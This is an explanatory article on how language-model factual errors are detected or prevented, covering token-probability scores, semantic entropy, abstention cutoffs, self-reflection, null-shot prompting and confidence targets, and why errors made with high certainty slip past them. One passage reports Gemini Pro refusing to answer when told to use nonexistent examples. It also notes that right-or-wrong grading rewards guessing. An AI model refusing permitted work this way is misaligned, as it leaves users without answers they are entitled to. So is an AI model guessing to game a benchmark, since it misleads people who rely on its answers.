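# Confidence-based and prompt-based methods against factual errors in language models, and why they fail on some kinds of error

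## What are these methods trying to catch, and how is success measured?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from an enormous body of text. Its false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations, are as fluent as its true ones. Many methods try to catch or prevent hallucinations, some by measuring how certain the model is of its answer and others by changing the wording of the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

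A language model can give a wrong answer even when the right one isn't missing from the model. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. When asked "What is the national animal of Greenland?" after a plain prompt with three worked examples, the model correctly answered "Polar bear". When the prompt instead had one worked example and an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Because both the instruction and the number of examples changed, the case doesn't prove that the request for truth caused the error.

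### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, the text "The study found that" might be followed by "participants" with a probability of 8 percent, "women" with 6 percent, "men" with 5 percent, and thousands of other tokens with smaller probabilities. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the rule picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. An answer like "Polar bear" is therefore the result of a few such selections, and the first largely determines the rest.

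The simplest selection rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the resulting text is not necessarily the most probable text as a whole, because the rule looks only one step ahead. The alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on one prompt can end in different answers.

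Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely words. The program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them so they add up to one. Suppose the model gives "polar" 60 percent, "Arctic" 30 and "musk" 10. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 2 they flatten to about 47, 33 and 19. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

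These probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next in a particular text, although they are also the obvious place to look for signs of doubt. The 60% on "polar" can change when the earlier text changes, even if the facts about Greenland stay the same.

The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only on raw text and treats an instruction as more text to continue. Developers usually train it further, on instructions paired with good responses and on people's rankings of competing responses, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in ordinary chat assistants. This further training changes the token probabilities, so a measure of certainty that works on a base model may not work on an instruction-tuned one. The Llama model in the Greenland case was a base model, so it treated the demand for accuracy as the opening of a document. That makes the switch to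 "Arctic fox" a little less surprising, but it doesn't fully explain the problem, because Simhi and colleagues found the same sort of error in instruction-tuned models.

### Questions with known answers

Most of the relevant experiments use what *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls closed-book question answering. The model gets the question without any documents or a search engine, and has to answer from its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Answers are short, and each question comes with a correct one written in advance.

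Two datasets supply most of the questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is about the genre in which Callan Pinckney's system became a best-selling book and video franchise (fitness). The dataset began as a reading test, with about six supporting documents per question, which closed-book studies leave out. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) took real, anonymised Google queries and had annotators mark the answer on a Wikipedia page, if the page held one. The public release has more than 307,000 training examples. Without the page, these queries are much harder than the TriviaQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B was right on all six tries for 66 percent of the TriviaQA questions that Simhi and colleagues used, and for 31 percent of those from Natural Questions.

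A person or a program then has to grade the answers. Exact match compares the text of the model's answer with the text of the reference answer. It is easy to run but strict, so "Ursus maritimus" is marked wrong if the reference is "polar bear". Simhi and colleagues graded this way and checked forty supposed errors by hand, of which one was essentially correct. That is reassuring, although a sample of forty can't rule out that a little over ten percent of all the supposed errors are actually correct.

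The other common grader is a judge model, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the reference. Its verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared several judges with human labels on 900 answers, 300 of them from the model Mistral-7B. The human annotator had accepted 147 of those 300 as correct. When GPT-5.4 was instructed to check whether the reference answer supported each answer, it marked 144 of the 147 as hallucinations. When it was instructed to check factual correctness instead, it marked only 40 of them as hallucinations, but it also missed 17 real errors, compared with none under the first instructions.

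Most of these wrong rejections come from extra detail in the answer. If the reference says "polar bear" and the model adds that the animal also appears on Greenland's coat of arms, the addition is true but the reference doesn't support it. Even a capable judge can make this mistake, though Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected only 28 of the same 147 answers under the first instructions and 24 under the second. One common word-overlap score made the opposite mistake, passing 81 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers.

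Grading errors also distort a detector's score. When the grader marks a correct answer as an error, a detector that rightly lets the answer pass is penalized. Simhi and colleagues are fairly well protected against this because they dropped questions with long reference answers and cut the model off after five tokens, which leaves little room for elaboration. Studies of longer answers are more exposed to these errors.

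### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception of something that isn't there. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection to using the word for language models, which is that they are indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving anything. A more practical problem is that researchers use the word for different things.

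*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to its source. In work on summaries, it became any statement that the source document doesn't support, even a true one. The term later came to mean fluent text that is wrong about the world. In the paper's example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies factual questions might not, because it's true.

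Researchers who use "hallucination" to mean factual error still disagree about whether it includes wrong answers that express doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to limit the term to wrong answers that express no uncertainty. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35 percent define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four said their own work had done so.

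Kim and colleagues would classify the wrong answer "I'm not sure, but maybe the Arctic fox" as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. Simhi and colleagues would call it a hallucination because they count any answer that differs from the reference as one. There is a good argument for the narrower definition, since "I'm not sure" warns the reader, but a person who needed the fact still doesn't have it. The term "factual error", meaning an answer that contradicts the facts, avoids most of this disagreement and allows the model's expression of doubt to be recorded separately.

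### Detecting, correcting, withholding

A method can handle the answer "Arctic fox" in three ways. Detection flags the answer as suspect. Correction replaces it with "polar bear". Abstention withholds it, either because the model says "I don't know" or because a rule blocks the output.

Papers often call the last two "mitigation", but they define the term differently. Simhi and colleagues give credit for abstention, while Kim and colleagues count an error as mitigated only if the method ends up with the right answer, so their mitigation rates are not comparable. The first standard is much easier to meet, since a method that refused every question would mitigate every error. Such a method would be useless, so the score must also reflect what happens to answers that were already correct.

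Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite fault, because they reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a false answer, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target in the question and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a target of 90 percent, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right then expects to lose a point by answering (0.8 minus 1.8), so it does better to abstain. Under the usual grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.8.

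### The measures

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. A detector flags 150 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. The first three rows below use these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of right answers that the detector flags | 80 of 800, or 10 percent |
| Recall on errors | Share of wrong answers that the detector flags | 150 of 200, or 75 percent |
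| Overall accuracy | Share of all answers that the detector treats correctly | 150 flagged errors plus 720 passed right answers, or 87 percent |
| AUROC | Chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspect than a random right one; 0.5 is guessing | Wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 for suspicion, right ones 0.5 and 0.1: the wrong answer ranks higher in 3 of 4 pairs, or 0.75 |
| Calibration | Match between stated confidence and actual success | Of 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence, about 90 are right |

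Overall accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 80 percent on this test and catch no errors. Simhi and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on errors, which is the same as recall, and accuracy on correct answers, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

False alarms and recall both depend on a cutoff, the level of suspicion at which the detector flags an answer. A lower cutoff catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff because it measures only how well the detector ranks errors above correct answers. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but not for deciding where to set the cutoff.

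Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. They reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training on scored outputs) and less so afterward.

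Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving a set of well-calibrated scores, for example, ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for its models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.128 to 0.091, and AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.742 to 0.781. Even with good calibration, about ten of every 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence are wrong, and no cutoff can separate them from the other ninety because all 100 have the same score.

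### Two families and a puzzle

Confidence-based methods compute a score from the model's token probabilities, or from the agreement among several sampled answers, and flag or block the answer when the score indicates low confidence. Prompt-based methods change only the instructions or wording the model receives, in the hope of getting a correct answer, an admission of doubt or a useful self-check.

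Both kinds of method can score respectably on a whole test set. But a certainty-based method would catch the wrong answer "Arctic fox" only if the model gave it a low probability. When Simhi and colleagues separated out the errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can give the right answer, certainty-based methods did far worse on them than on errors in general, and prompt-based methods dropped even further. A method can therefore score well over all errors while missing most errors of one kind, if that kind is a minority and has little effect on the average.

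## How is a model's certainty measured and used to block errors?

The scores used in confidence-based methods differ widely in how much computation they need. Some use the token probabilities of the model's single answer and need no extra computation. Others require the model to answer the same question several times, often ten, which takes roughly ten times as much computation when ten answers are used.

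### Scores from a single answer

The score that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer's first token. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses only this token because later ones often have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. For example, "fox" is very likely after "Arctic". An instruction-tuned model may open with "The answer is", so the paper's program skips a fixed list of such words and symbols to find where the answer starts.

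A related score is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. Suppose "Arctic" has a probability of 50 percent. If "polar" has 45 percent, the gap is only 5 points, and the two tokens were almost equally likely. If no other token has more than 2 percent, the gap is at least 48 points. The first-token probability is 50 percent in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

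Both scores ignore most of a long answer. The alternative is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Programs usually work with its negative logarithm, called the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

A higher value means a less probable answer. But long answers are improbable simply because they are long. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.81, while twenty give about 0.12. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens removes this effect, but it also discards useful information if longer answers are less reliable. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that this correction had a large effect on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied paragraph, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all the answers are short.

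### Scores from repeated answers

Predictive entropy extends the whole-answer probability to several samples. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as more outcomes become likely. A language model has far too many possible answers to add up, so Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, estimate the entropy from N sampled answers:

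PE ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(answer | question)

Predictive entropy is estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of sampled answers. It requires repeated answers and their token probabilities, and it counts differences in wording as uncertainty about the facts. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

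A model's certainty can be measured without token probabilities by sampling several answers and comparing them. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 and tried two scores. Sampling repetition is the share of samples that match the greedy answer. Sampling diversity is 1 − U/S, where S is the number of samples and U is the number of different answers among them. Despite its name, the diversity score rises with agreement, from 0 for ten different answers to 0.9 for ten identical ones, so Cole and colleagues treat it as a measure of confidence.

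Simhi and colleagues borrow this formula for their sampling method but call the result an uncertainty score, even though it rises when the answers agree. The mistake is probably only in the wording. If their program had treated agreement as uncertainty, it would have blocked the most consistent answers, and the certainty-based methods tested in *HACK* would be unlikely to have done as well as they did on errors in general.

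Both of Cole and colleagues' scores compare answers as strings, ignoring only capitals and punctuation, so "polar bear" and "a polar bear" count as different answers. This does little harm when answers are a word or two long. In their tests, comparing answers with a model trained to recognise equivalent ones brought no meaningful improvement. The problem is much worse with full sentences, because two samples rarely match word for word.

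### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures disagreement among meanings instead of strings. It works in three steps:

1. The program samples several answers to the same question.
2. It groups the answers that mean the same thing. For this it uses an entailment model, a smaller language model that judges whether one text follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. The program includes the question in this comparison, because "Paris" on its own doesn't imply anything about France.
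3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, which gives a probability p(c) for each meaning c, and computes the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7 percent accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA. The grouping adds little computation, because ten answers make at most 45 pairs and the program needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group.

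The grouping can still go wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Because a year doesn't imply a particular day, the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

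The calculation itself is short. In this example the numbers are invented. A model answers the question about Greenland's national animal ten times. Five answers mean the Arctic fox, three the polar bear and two the musk ox. With these shares as the probabilities of the meanings, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for three meanings is ln 3, or about 1.10, so 1.03 indicates strong disagreement. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were "Arctic fox" or if all ten were "polar bear", because the only share would be 1 and ln 1 is 0.

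The original method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, so it needs access to those probabilities, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out. The version in the example only counts answers, so it works with any model that returns text. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this version cluster-assignment entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used it on GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't expose the model's token probabilities at the time. They found that it did about as well as the original method on other models.

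However, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that counting underestimates the true entropy at practical sample sizes, because small samples miss rare meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5 percent, for example, has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten samples. The paper's correction, which estimates the true number of meanings, also made the score better at detecting wrong answers. The bias depends mainly on the number of samples, so it matters less when comparing scores computed from the same number. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) therefore still uses the count, but keeps the number of samples fixed.

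Simhi and colleagues give a different formula, which also comes from Kuhn and colleagues:

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ log p(c | question)

Here C is the number of groups, and every meaning has equal weight however often it came up. For the split of five, three and two, this gives 1.17 instead of 1.03. If eight answers agreed and the other two each had a meaning of their own, the ordinary formula would give 0.64 and the equal-weight formula 1.61. With equal weights, this case would look less certain than the five-three-two split, even though more answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues call their formula an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but that would be true only if the average were taken over all the samples instead of over the groups. Ten answers with one meaning score zero under both formulas, so the choice doesn't affect the answers that look most certain.

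None of these scores requires any training, which is one of the properties by which a survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), sorts such methods. They differ in the two other requirements shown here:

| Score | Formula | Answers needed | Token probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | p(first token) | 1 | Yes |
| Top-two gap | p(most likely token) − p(second most likely) | 1 | Yes |
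| Negative log-likelihood | −Σ log p(token) | 1 | Yes |
| Predictive entropy | −(1/N) Σ log p(answer) | About 10 | Yes |
| Sampling diversity | 1 − U/S | About 10 | No |
| Semantic entropy, original | −Σ p(c) log p(c) | About 10 | Yes |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | The same, with shares of samples as p(c) | About 10 | No |

Ten is a convention. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) saves computation by sampling only until the estimate of the entropy is precise enough.

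### From a score to a decision

To block anything, the program also needs a cutoff. Simhi and colleagues choose theirs with a rule from earlier work. They take a set of wrong answers (H) and a set of correct ones (F), each with a certainty score C, and look for the cutoff t that makes the fewest mistakes:

T* = the t that minimises (number of H with C > t) + (number of F with C < t)

The first count is the errors that would get through, and the second is the right answers that the rule would block.

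The best cutoff depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. In an invented set of 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a cutoff of 0.5 lets 40 wrong answers through and blocks 90 right ones, for 130 mistakes. A cutoff of 0.3 lets 60 wrong answers through but blocks only 27 right ones, for 87 mistakes, so the rule picks 0.3. If only a random 100 of the right answers are kept, the cutoff of 0.5 makes about 50 mistakes (40 plus 10) and the cutoff of 0.3 makes about 63 (60 plus 3), so the rule picks 0.5.

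Real datasets can be even more unbalanced. In one test on TriviaQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer when asked plainly, Simhi and colleagues counted 643 wrong answers and 17,180 right ones. Tuning on the natural proportions gave lower cutoffs, which blocked fewer right answers but classed more of the errors as certain. They therefore tuned on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which was a stricter test of their claim that high-certainty errors exist.

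Someone who runs a question-answering service might prefer the natural proportions. In the invented example, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5 on the full set stops 20 more errors and blocks 63 more right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but the rule gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

Other studies report results over many cutoffs, or choose the cutoff that gives a target accuracy or rejection rate. Cole and colleagues measure the largest share of questions a system can answer while staying at least 80 percent accurate. Tomani and colleagues reject a fixed share of answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measure the accuracy of the rest.

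### Results on ordinary errors

These scores work fairly well on short factual questions. Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with a 30-billion-parameter OPT base model, which answered about half of them correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83. The ten samples per question contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA, where semantic entropy had 0.77. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower settings made the samples too similar and higher ones made them less accurate.

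Cole and colleagues found that on PaLM, a large Google model, the probability of the whole answer ranked answers about as well as repetition across samples, which takes more compute. Repetition scored 0.844 on TriviaQA and probability 0.826. On Natural Questions, restricted to questions with one clear meaning, repetition scored 0.830 and probability 0.843. Repetition was much better calibrated, however, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.052 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.205 for probability.

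The benefit of abstention depended heavily on how hard the questions were. PaLM answered 72.5 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and a system could reach 80 percent accuracy by answering only the 88 percent on which repetition was highest. On Natural Questions, where PaLM's initial accuracy was 51.7 percent, reaching 80 percent meant leaving more than half of the questions unanswered.

Tomani and colleagues tested abstention on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on human feedback. The model answered 84.4 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly. Rejecting the 5 percent of answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy to 86.0 percent, and rejecting 25 percent raised it to 92.6 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 156 are wrong. Rejecting 250 must therefore remove roughly 100 errors along with 150 right answers, leaving about 55 errors.

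The further training made the models more confident and their answers less varied, but semantic entropy ranked TriviaQA answers better after training (0.85) than before (0.78). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, semantic entropy was useless both before (0.46) and after (0.43).

Farquhar and colleagues ran the broadest of these early tests, on 30 combinations of models and tasks with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the strings. Grouping answers by meaning helps more here than it would with one-word answers, because there are many more ways to say the same thing in a sentence.

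More recent work gives similar results for trivia but worse ones for academic and professional subjects. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.851 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.816 with Qwen3 8B. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the AUROCs were only 0.706 and 0.637, respectively.

The choice of model can matter even more than the choice of task. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested four commercial models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They compared scores that use the token probabilities of a single answer with scores that need only text, most of which measure agreement among ten samples. The best AUROC of each kind was:

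| Model | Token probabilities, one answer | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.611 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.542 | 0.845 |

A developer who tested token probabilities on GPT-4o and then switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had a measure of certainty that performed close to chance. Sampling takes more computation but was far steadier on these questions. On one of the maths sets, though, GPT-4o's token probabilities did somewhat better than sampling (0.839 against 0.798).

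Chauhan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to combine the scores. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 labelled answers, but many of the gains were only a few hundredths. They warn that a fixed cutoff for an individual score may fail on another model or subject.

Two other studies suggest that uncertainty scores work best on short factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the best of 16 methods had an AUROC of 0.872 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. With two more sources added, the best AUROC was 0.788. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on three older open models. Their tasks also included long answers, questions about things that don't exist, and answers that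 had to stick to a supplied document. The link between uncertainty and error varied widely and was often weak, and a score that ranked near the top in one setting could do much worse in another.

### When are wrong answers less certain?

All of these methods assume that wrong answers are generally less certain than right ones. Simhi and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, which is that a model tends to make errors when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and that its certainty is then low. This is reasonable when several guesses are about equally plausible. For example, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Repeated sampling is well suited to catching such errors. They seem to be common, since sampled answers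 to TriviaQA questions had more distinct meanings when the model answered wrongly.

The assumption can fail in two directions. A right answer may look uncertain because the question has several possible meanings. For example, the answer to "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" depends on which game is new. Cole and colleagues note that over half of the questions in a widely used version of Natural Questions are underspecified in some way. A model could give a different correct answer each time, and a program that treats varied answers as a sign that the model doesn't know would block them all.

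A wrong answer may also look certain. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model can repeat it in every sample, and Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy isn't suited to such errors. The prompt can have a similar effect. All ten samples start from the same text, so if that text makes "Arctic fox" far more probable than "polar bear", most samples will answer "Arctic fox". A higher temperature helps only if "polar bear" still has a reasonable share of the probability. When all ten answers are "Arctic fox", the entropy is zero, so any cutoff that blocks them also blocks every right answer that the model gives ten times out of ten.

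## How do prompting methods try to prevent or expose errors?

A different prompt might change a model's answer, which a confidence cutoff can't do, because every token probability depends on the text before it. For example, a new prompt might lead a model that answered "Arctic fox" ten times out of ten to answer "polar bear" instead. Some prompting methods put an instruction before the question, where it can change the answer. Others let the model answer and then ask it about what it wrote.

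### Instructions before the answer

The simplest prompting method is to ask the model to be accurate. Simhi and colleagues wrote ten such instructions, including "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." An instruction like this gives the model no new facts, so it can help only while the model is choosing its answer, by making accurate text more likely.

They gave these instructions to three base models and asked each one only questions it had already answered correctly six times out of six. The models still got 4 to 5 percent of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and 8 to 12 percent of those from Natural Questions. Mistral-7B, for example, placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. The tone of the prompt made little difference. On TriviaQA, Llama's error rate was 5.3 percent when the prompt demanded the truth, 4.9 percent when it was written in the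 voice of a persona, and 6.2 percent when it was a badly spelled story about a student who only needs to pass a test.

These rates don't show that asking for the truth does harm, because they cover only questions the models had always got right. On those questions, a new prompt could lower accuracy but not raise it. The count leaves out any questions on which the instructions corrected an error.

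In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) describe null-shot prompting, which opens the prompt by telling the model to use the examples in an "Examples" section that does not exist. Real worked examples often improve answers, and this instruction may lead the model to answer as if the prompt contained some. The paper presents the method as a way to exploit hallucination rather than fix it.

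On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the phrase raised PaLM 2's score by 7.0 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 1.2 percent. It lowered GPT-4 Turbo's by 0.9 percent and Gemini Pro's by 64 percent. These are relative changes, so a 7 percent rise would take a model from 600 right answers to 642. Taveekitworachai and colleagues think Gemini's score collapsed because the model refused to answer without the missing examples.

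A prompt can also tell the model, before it answers, that it may say "I don't know". This makes the model more likely to abstain, and the hope is that it will do so when in doubt. A hint may not be enough. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Other prompts are more explicit. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave four-way multiple-choice questions a fifth option and told models to pick it if no answer was clearly correct, adding "It's better to be safe than sorry." A prompt like this can stop a model from giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't supply the right one.

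### Questions after the answer

Self-reflection checks an answer after the model has given it. In the version Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, the program adds "The above answer is: A. True B. False" after the model's answer and withholds that answer if the model picks B. This form of self-reflection can detect an error but can't correct it, because the original answer never changes.

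The method assumes that a model can recognise a wrong answer it has just produced. This is possible because judging a proposed answer is a different task from recalling one. But the model uses the same parameters for both tasks, and the wrong answer is now part of the text. Feng and colleagues mention confirmation bias as one reason to doubt that a model can check itself.

They also asked the model "Do you need more information to answer this question? (Yes or No)" and treated a yes as an abstention. Because this prompt is about the question rather than a particular answer, it is better suited to finding gaps in knowledge than slips.

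In chain-of-verification prompting, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues contrast with their own method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and then revises the draft. If the draft says "Arctic fox", a useful check would be "Which animal is on Greenland's coat of arms?" If the model answers "polar bear", the conflict gives it a reason to change the draft. This makes verification one of the few prompting methods that could correct an error after the fact. But a question about a single fact leaves little to check, and if the model merely repeats the original question, it may well repeat its mistake.

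Simhi and colleagues chose self-reflection and null-shot prompting to represent prompting methods in their comparison. They ran both only on instruction-tuned models, because these methods depend on the model following an instruction.

### Asking for a number

A program can also ask the model how confident it is. Feng and colleagues used the prompt "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." They set a cutoff using labelled answers and withheld any answer whose stated probability fell below it.

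Stated confidence shares features with both confidence-based and prompt-based methods. Getting the number requires only a prompt, but the program uses it like any other certainty score, and Feng and colleagues classify it as calibration rather than prompting. Stated confidence is weaker evidence than a token probability, because the model writes "90 percent" one token at a time, just as it wrote "Arctic fox", and nothing forces that figure to match the probability it gave "Arctic fox".

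With ChatGPT, the figures were nearly useless for deciding when to abstain. The published scores imply that the cutoff rejected at most about 1 percent of answers on three of the four tests and 87 percent on the fourth.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, studied how models express doubt in words rather than numbers. They argue that a model equally likely to answer "polar bear" and "Arctic fox" should hedge whichever answer it gives. Their measure compares how decisively the model words a claim with its internal confidence, and penalises both too little hedging and too much. The instruction-tuned models they tested scored poorly.

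A model's wording could match its internal confidence even when its answer is wrong. *MetaFaith* (2025) therefore measures this match separately from whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if every sampled answer is "Arctic fox", a faithful model would write that it is sure, even if that answer is wrong.

Models also don't reliably act on the confidence they state. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt set a minimum confidence for answering. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the minimum than when it was below. Most stated confidence levels were close to 100 percent, so they gave little basis for deciding when to answer.

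*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference. Moon notes that the same study got better scores when a program applied a cutoff to the stated confidence levels afterwards. The confidence levels therefore contained some useful information that the models weren't using.

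### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose confidence targets, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. Their instruction tells the model to "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is a target between 0 and 1, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. The expected score for answering is

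E = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays if E is greater than zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying both sides by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two pt terms cancel, and what remains is p > t.

With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a probability of two-thirds.) A model with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At 90 percent, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and it should answer.

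But the model has to supply p itself. If it gives "Arctic fox" a probability of 0.9, its expected score for answering is 0.6 points, so it follows the instruction correctly by answering, and loses 3 points because the answer is wrong. A target of 0.95 would prevent this error, but it would also block every correct answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.9. A confidence target is a certainty cutoff that the model applies to itself, so it wouldn't catch errors made with high certainty even if the model followed the instruction perfectly.

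*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, uses a simpler form of the same rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, so, as before, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if p is greater than t.

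### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Confidence targets are meant to fix right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, whatever the model believes. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that never does.

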